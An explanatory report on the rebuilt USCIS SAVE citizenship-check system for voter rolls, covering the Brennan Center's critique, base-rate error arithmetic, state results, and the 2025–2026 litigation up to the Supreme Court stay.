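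Voters may also struggle to correct a wrong record. GAO's auditors spent six months in 2016 following the instructions that USCIS gave to people whose status it could not verify, and judged the correction process largely ineffective. The Center adds that in 2025 the administration largely shut down the USCIS ombudsman and the DHS civil rights office, which might have noticed a pattern of errors.

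### One voter's path through the new check

Marta, an invented voter, moved to the United States in 1996 with permission to work and got a Social Security number that year, so Social Security gave her code "B". She became a citizen in 2008 and registered to vote, but never told Social Security that she had naturalized.

In 2025 Marta's state uploads its voter list with names, birth dates and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. SAVE opens a case for her and sends her details to Social Security. Social Security replies that her name, birth date and number match and that her citizenship code is "B". SAVE has found the right person, but the code has been wrong for seventeen years.

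The result now depends on whether Social Security also has her Alien Registration Number, which DHS assigns to immigrants. If it does, SAVE can use that number to find her naturalization in the immigration files and confirm that she is a citizen. If it doesn't, SAVE probably can't find the file, and the state receives no confirmation.

Under the old procedure, a USCIS employee would then have searched for Marta by hand. Now SAVE prompts the election office to try again with an immigration number, which the office doesn't have, or to send her to Social Security to update her record. The office writes to her. She stays registered if she finds her naturalization certificate and sends a copy, but she could lose her registration if she has moved and never sees the letter. A critic described this danger to The Washington Times (2026).

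### Why a small error rate can produce mostly false flags

Very few noncitizens register to vote, so even an accurate check can flag more citizens than noncitizens. Suppose a hypothetical state has 5,000,000 registered voters, of whom 500 are noncitizens, and SAVE flags all 500. If SAVE also fails to confirm 1 percent of the 4,999,500 citizens, and the state treats each of them as flagged, that adds 49,995 citizens. Only about 1 percent of the 50,495 flagged voters would then be noncitizens.

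In this example SAVE gives the right answer for 99 percent of all voters, yet about 99 percent of its flags are wrong. The result depends heavily on the share of citizens it fails to confirm:

| Citizens not confirmed (invented rate) | Citizens flagged | Noncitizens flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49,995 | 500 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | about 5,000 | 500 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | about 500 | 500 | about 50% |

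Even if SAVE flags every noncitizen on the list, most of its flags will be wrong if it flags more citizens than noncitizens. In this case, that happens when it fails to confirm citizenship for more than about one citizen in 10,000.

Real flags have been far more accurate than those in the first row of the table. PolitiFact reported that federal officials referred for investigation only about 0.02 percent of the names they processed, and News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) describes a study in which 22 percent of the people flagged were citizens. The example counts failures to confirm citizenship, which is a broader category than referrals.

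The number of noncitizens on voter lists is uncertain. The Center's survey of the 2016 election found 30 suspected cases of noncitizen voting among 23.5 million votes, a much lower rate than the 500 in 5,000,000 assumed here. But the survey counted votes rather than registrations, and it could not include cases that officials did not suspect.

Protect Democracy's *DOGE and state voter rolls* applies similar reasoning to an early DOGE announcement. DOGE had referred 57 people for prosecution as noncitizen voters, out of about 5 million immigrants who received Social Security numbers through one program. The advocacy group noted that a well-run DNA test has a false positive rate of around 0.001 percent, which would produce about 50 false matches in a group that size. The comparison shows why such a small number of matches needs checking one by one, though it doesn't show that any of the 57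 were innocent.

### What USCIS and the Center tell election officials

Before the overhaul, USCIS's best-known accuracy figure for SAVE was 99 percent. It came from monthly samples of about 385 cases that staff had already researched by hand. It therefore measured the accuracy of this manual step, called additional verification, which Social Security number searches now skip. For the automated step, USCIS checked 64 cases a month to see whether SAVE had copied its source records correctly. This check could not detect errors in the records themselves.

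Supporters of the new SAVE consider its error rate acceptable. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project told The Washington Times in May 2026 that 98 percent accuracy was good for a government program. If that means SAVE gives the right answer for 98 percent of voters, a state with five million voters would still have to resolve 100,000 wrong or missing answers.

USCIS states in its guidance that a SAVE result is not conclusive proof that someone is a noncitizen, according to Biometric Update's *USCIS expands program to verify voter citizenship using partial Social Security numbers*. When SAVE cannot verify a voter's citizenship, the state must take further steps, such as contacting the voter and letting them provide documents. DHS also stresses that election offices, not SAVE, decide who may vote.

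The Center accepts that officials may use SAVE but wants them to do so "with great care". It tells them to follow the full verification procedure even if the administration plays it down, and to give voters notice and a chance to respond before removing anyone. It argues that removing voters solely on the basis of a first search would probably be unconstitutional in at least some cases. It also says officials can find noncitizens on the rolls in other ways, such as by using what people say about their citizenship when called for jury duty.

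Even a careful election office burdens voters when it writes to ask for proof of citizenship. The Center estimates that 21 million American citizens don't have easy access to a passport, birth certificate or similar document, so some eligible voters may be unable to provide it. The Center also objects to USCIS's newer guidance, which recommends telling unconfirmed voters that they can contact Social Security. This leaves voters to correct a federal record that the government failed to keep current.

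The Center also worried about how politicians would use unverified results. Its lawyer Jasleen Singh told CyberScoop that the overhaul looked like the "latest tool" for promoting a false story about noncitizen voting. In its brief, the Center urged the public to be skeptical of any claim of widespread fraud based on SAVE searches. *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* (Singh, 2026) repeated the warning before the midterm elections.

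States can still use the rebuilt tool because the Supreme Court allowed it in September 2026, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that in December the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the sole test of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. That conclusion is close to the Brennan Center's advice.

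## The legal case against the new SAVE and what states found

In a July 2025 brief, the Brennan Center raised legal objections to the new SAVE and criticized its data. It worded the privacy objections cautiously, writing that the use of Social Security records "may run afoul of federal law". The caution made sense, because each objection rests on a premise that the Center had not proved or that a court could reject.

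### The Center's objections

The objection that the government had given no public notice was the easiest to check. When the brief appeared on 21 July, two months after the overhaul, the government had not published a new or updated system of records notice covering SAVE's access to Social Security data. The objection holds only if existing notices did not already cover the exchange. It seems they did not, since SAVE had never before searched records on most US-born citizens, and DHS did eventually issue a new notice.

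The Center also warned that Social Security might be disclosing records without authority. That would be true only if no Privacy Act exception covered the transfer to DHS and no other statute permitted it. The Center did not try to show either. It wrote that the answer would depend on how DHS and DOGE used or disclosed the data.

The Center's argument under the Administrative Procedure Act depends on a Privacy Act violation. If the missing notice or the transfer broke the Privacy Act, the overhaul would also be "contrary to law," and a court could set it aside.

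The Center's constitutional objection to removing voters on a first search alone applies to states rather than DHS. A state avoids this particular violation if it takes the later steps required by its agreement with USCIS.

The Center also objected to the loss of oversight, though closing an office does not make SAVE unlawful. It said that shutting most of the DHS civil rights office and the USCIS ombudsman may itself have broken the law, and that the administration had abandoned about 600 civil rights investigations. The civil rights office also belonged to a council that oversees data transfers and whose future was unknown. The closures matter to voters only if the offices would have caught SAVE's mistakes. The brief gives no example of their doing so, and both offices were open when the lapses in additional verification that GAO reported in 2017 occurred.

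### The late notice and the 1996 law

DHS published its new notice on 31 October 2025, a month after the League of Women Voters, EPIC and others sued. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that DHS and Social Security issued their notices retroactively, received tens of thousands of negative comments and did not change their plans. By October, state voting agencies had already submitted more than 46 million voter queries, according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026).

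A late notice can probably fix only part of the defect. It can describe what the system does from then on and set out a routine use that covers later disclosures, but it comes too late for people to object to 46 million searches that states have already run. Inviting comments also serves less purpose once an agency has built the system and states depend on it. In June 2026 the district court threw out the notices along with the program.

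The government's main defense relies on section 1373 of the immigration code, not on the notice. The section is part of the 1996 law that requires DHS to answer agencies asking about a person's status. It also bars any government entity or official from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The government reads these words as overriding the limits in the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, which would mean Social Security was free to share its citizenship records with DHS.

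### League of Women Voters v. DHS

EPIC's *Homeland Security Citizenship Data Lawsuit* lists the plaintiffs who tested these arguments in court as the League, its Virginia and Louisiana chapters, EPIC and several individuals. The Center was not a plaintiff. The plaintiffs made the Privacy Act argument and two others that the Center's brief had not developed. They argued that a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act prohibits the disclosure, and that the overhaul was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agencies had not made a reasoned decision.

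Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to block the system in November 2025 because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. After full briefing, she ruled for them on 22 June 2026, finding that the agencies had no statutory authority for the overhaul and had broken all three laws. She wrote that they had "haphazardly combined and repurposed the private information of millions of Americans". DHS's general counsel, James Percival, replied in a social media post that mocked opponents for fighting to stop the government from solving a problem they say doesn't exist (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). In July, Deese (2026) reported in *Federal judges clash over DHS SAVE database for voter roll citizenship checks* that another federal judge had issued a conflicting ruling.

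The government then asked for a stay, which would have let it use the system during its appeal. The D.C. Circuit refused on 4 September in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), with one of three judges dissenting. The majority objected that the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing in the district court.

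Three weeks later the Supreme Court granted the stay by a vote of six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). The unsigned opinion in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) accepted that the plaintiffs probably had standing. One League member, a naturalized citizen in Louisiana, had shown that Social Security's records did not reflect her citizenship. She would probably have had to send the state more proof, which the Court counted as an injury.

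On the merits, the majority thought section 1373 probably overrides the other statutes. Otherwise, it reasoned, an official holding citizenship records would have to break section 1373 by withholding them or the privacy laws by sharing them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson answered that section 1373 restrains entities and officials, not statutes, so it does not apply when Congress itself forbids a disclosure. The majority called this distinction "illusory" because a law restricts sharing only when an official invokes it to refuse a request.

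Jackson's reading fits the words of section 1373 more closely, but the majority has a good answer in DHS's duty to reply to states. If DHS must tell a state whether someone is a citizen, it would be odd for the law to deny it the best available record. The government faces a harder question about how much data section 1373 covers. The D.C. Circuit explained that when a state submits only the last four digits of a Social Security number, Social Security gives DHS the full number to keep in its own records. It isn't obvious that a Social Security number is information "regarding the citizenship or immigration status" of anyone.

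The September order is the latest ruling on SAVE in this case. It is a prediction about how the appeal will end, made without a full hearing, and the D.C. Circuit had ordered a faster schedule for the appeal. If the prediction is right, the Center's arguments about disclosure and the Administrative Procedure Act will fail. Its argument that states must not remove voters based on a first search will still apply, because section 1373 governs the sharing of information, not what a state does to a voter afterwards.

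### What the states found

In September 2026 Solicitor General D. John Sauer told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, NPR reported. That is about one voter in 2,270. The plaintiffs pointed out that the government had not released an error rate.

The Bipartisan Policy Center provides a partial substitute. It found that 22 percent of flagged people were citizens in four jurisdictions with detailed data. Nissenbaum describes this as "at least one in five American voters", but the figure covers only flagged voters. If the same share held nationally, about 6,300 of the 28,635 would be citizens. Four jurisdictions are too few to make that estimate reliable, and states differ in how much they check before counting someone as flagged.

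The state figures below are hard to compare for the same reason. Most come from FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), which draws partly on a joint investigation by ProPublica and the Texas Tribune.

| Place | Flagged or unconfirmed | Follow-up | Proved to be citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 of more than 18 million voters | Left to the counties, with no statewide total | At least 87 |
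| Travis County, Texas | 97 | Compared with state driver's license records | 11 |
| Potter County, Texas | 9 | Checked for proof of citizenship on file | 3 |
| Louisiana | 403 of 2.96 million voters | No clear count of completed checks | Unknown |
| Utah, first review | 8,836 of 71,314 voters sent to SAVE | State staff reviewed the remaining voters, then wrote to 486 | About 8,350 |

Texas announced its results in October 2025 and sent the names to its counties without clear guidance. Only some counties investigated. Some wrote to everyone on the list and removed people who did not reply. In the counties that compared their lists with license records, more than 5 percent of the flagged voters were citizens. Reporters counted at least 87 citizens across 29 counties, about 3 percent of the voters the state flagged. The true number is probably higher, because many counties did not check.

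In September 2025, Louisiana announced that it had flagged 390 voters as possible noncitizens, and it later raised the number to 403. Of these, 83 had voted at least once since the 1980s. It is unclear how many of the 83 were later confirmed as noncitizens, so neither 403 nor 83 is a count of proven cases.

Utah did the most thorough review. Officials compared 2 million voters with driver's license data and sent only the 71,314 unclear cases to SAVE, which resolved all but 8,836. State staff then confirmed most of the remainder from other information. They wrote to the last 486 voters, and 52 replied. In January 2026 the state announced that it had confirmed one noncitizen on the rolls, who had never voted. Friedman and Orey report that a further audit in April, which they credit SAVE with making possible, found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens.

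Utah's review supports both sides. SAVE cleared about 88 percent of the difficult cases, which saved the state a lot of work. But state staff could confirm in other ways that about 94 percent of the remaining people were citizens. If Utah had treated everyone SAVE could not clear as a suspected noncitizen, it would have wrongly accused thousands of citizens.

In Missouri, more than 70 county clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state house that their lists of suspected noncitizens were "deeply flawed". The lists included voters whom the clerks had personally registered at naturalization ceremonies. The letter is good evidence of errors, but it doesn't include an error rate.

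### False claims of fraud

The Center's first prediction was that politicians would use SAVE to support false claims of widespread fraud. In March 2026 Senator Mike Lee of Utah said that "at least tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands" of noncitizens were registered, and that SAVE would help identify the number. Jasleen Singh, a lawyer at the Center, called this "another outlandish claim without evidence".

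SAVE's results are consistent with Lee's lower figure but don't support the higher one. Applying September's national flag rate to the 174 million people registered in 2024 gives about 77,000 flags, including citizens flagged by mistake. Applying the results of Utah's April audit gives about 4,500 confirmed or likely noncitizens. Utah may have an unusually clean list, and many states with large immigrant populations never shared theirs. Still, the gap between the two estimates shows how much the count can fall once officials investigate the flags. The Center for Election Innovation & Research, a separate nonprofit, found the same pattern in other states.

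Some officials who used SAVE reached the opposite conclusion from Lee's. Louisiana's secretary of state, Nancy Landry, said noncitizen registration and voting was "not a systemic problem" there. Utah's Republican lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson, said her state's review had found no widespread problem. In these two states, the results helped officials rebut fraud claims, although the Center expected the results to lend such claims a "veneer of legitimacy".

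A whistleblower's disclosure in September 2026 comes closer to what the Center feared. According to a letter released by Senator Padilla's office (2026), USCIS leaders moved fraud officers onto an "Unlawful Voter Initiative" and told each to investigate 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes per person. USCIS reportedly acknowledged in its training materials that the investigations would include citizens. These are allegations from an anonymous source, and the letter does not establish that the names came from SAVE.

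### Wrongful removals

The Center also predicted that states would remove eligible voters, and at least one case is well documented. Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalized. SAVE flagged him in Texas, and officials removed him from the rolls after he missed the deadline to answer a letter asking for proof of citizenship. Joffe-Block reports that he renewed his passport, got back on the rolls and voted in the spring 2026 primary and runoff. His case shows that notice does not always protect a citizen, though it differs from removal on a first search, which the Center called unconstitutional.

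Groups including the League of United Latin American Citizens have sued Texas over these removals. They argue that relying on SAVE breaks a federal rule requiring states to maintain voter lists in a uniform, nondiscriminatory way, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Opposition to Defendant Secretary of State’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The argument makes sense because SAVE's errors mainly affect citizens born abroad.

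Mass purges had not happened by late September, five weeks before the election. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported then that the federal effort had not removed enough voters to affect the midterms. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, Richer (2026) expected the Supreme Court's order to have little effect and thought it might slightly improve the voter rolls.

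Federal law was one reason to expect little change so late. It bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, a period that began in early August. The administration argues that this rule doesn't protect noncitizens, and the Supreme Court's majority noted that states may still make individual inquiries then. Sooknanan's ruling also kept the new SAVE out of use from late June to late September.

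These limits explain only part of the result. States had run more than 60 million voters through SAVE by April, two months before the ruling, so there was time for large removals. The main reasons these didn't happen were that SAVE flagged few people and many local officials checked the names. The Center had asked for this kind of careful use, but it depended on each county's choice.

### Investigations of election officials

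Third, the Center predicted that the government would investigate or prosecute election officials on false claims that they had let noncitizens register. Its *What to Expect Next in the Trump Administration’s Strategy* (2025), published in August, cited a New York Times report that the Justice Department was exploring criminal charges against officials over how they managed election systems. It also described a federal lawsuit demanding personal information about 17 noncitizens whom Orange County, California, had removed from its rolls. Sixteen of them had apparently reported themselves.

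Trump went further in an executive order on 31 March 2026, telling the attorney general to prioritize investigating and prosecuting officials who give ballots to ineligible voters. The Justice Department had also sued 29 states and the District of Columbia for refusing to hand over their voter lists. Both actions put pressure on election officials, but neither is a prosecution over a name that SAVE flagged.

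The Texas findings suggest how such a case could begin. Several counties found that their own staff had registered people who stated on the form that they were not citizens. SAVE was right about these voters, but an investigator could present a clerk's error as deliberate, so even correct results are risky for the officials who use SAVE.

### The voter-roll demands and the Center's later lawsuits

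By the time the Center published its August brief, the Justice Department had requested voter rolls from at least 15 states. The Center predicted that the government would use SAVE to check any rolls it obtained and then press states to remove voters.

The March 2026 order went beyond state lists. It told DHS to combine SAVE with other federal records and produce a list of adult citizens in each state, and it restricted mail voting. The Center challenged the order in court. On 3 September a federal judge blocked the administration from carrying out the mail-voting order for the midterms, according to *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* (Rivas, 2026). The title of a CBS News video also refers to a Supreme Court decision to block Trump's mail-in voting rules. The government missed its own deadline of 60 days before the election for the citizen lists, but officials indicated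 that the work was continuing. NPR noted that the Supreme Court's order on SAVE allows them to use the rebuilt tool for that work.

In June 2026 the Center also sued for records about the Justice Department's collection of voter rolls. That suit could force the department to release documents but could not stop the collection. Common Cause and other plaintiffs challenged the collection itself. On 9 October Sooknanan, who also heard the SAVE case, ruled the collection unlawful in several respects and vacated the policy. The government appealed a week later. On 2 November, the day before the election, Sooknanan (2026), in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, refused to suspend her ruling during the appeal.
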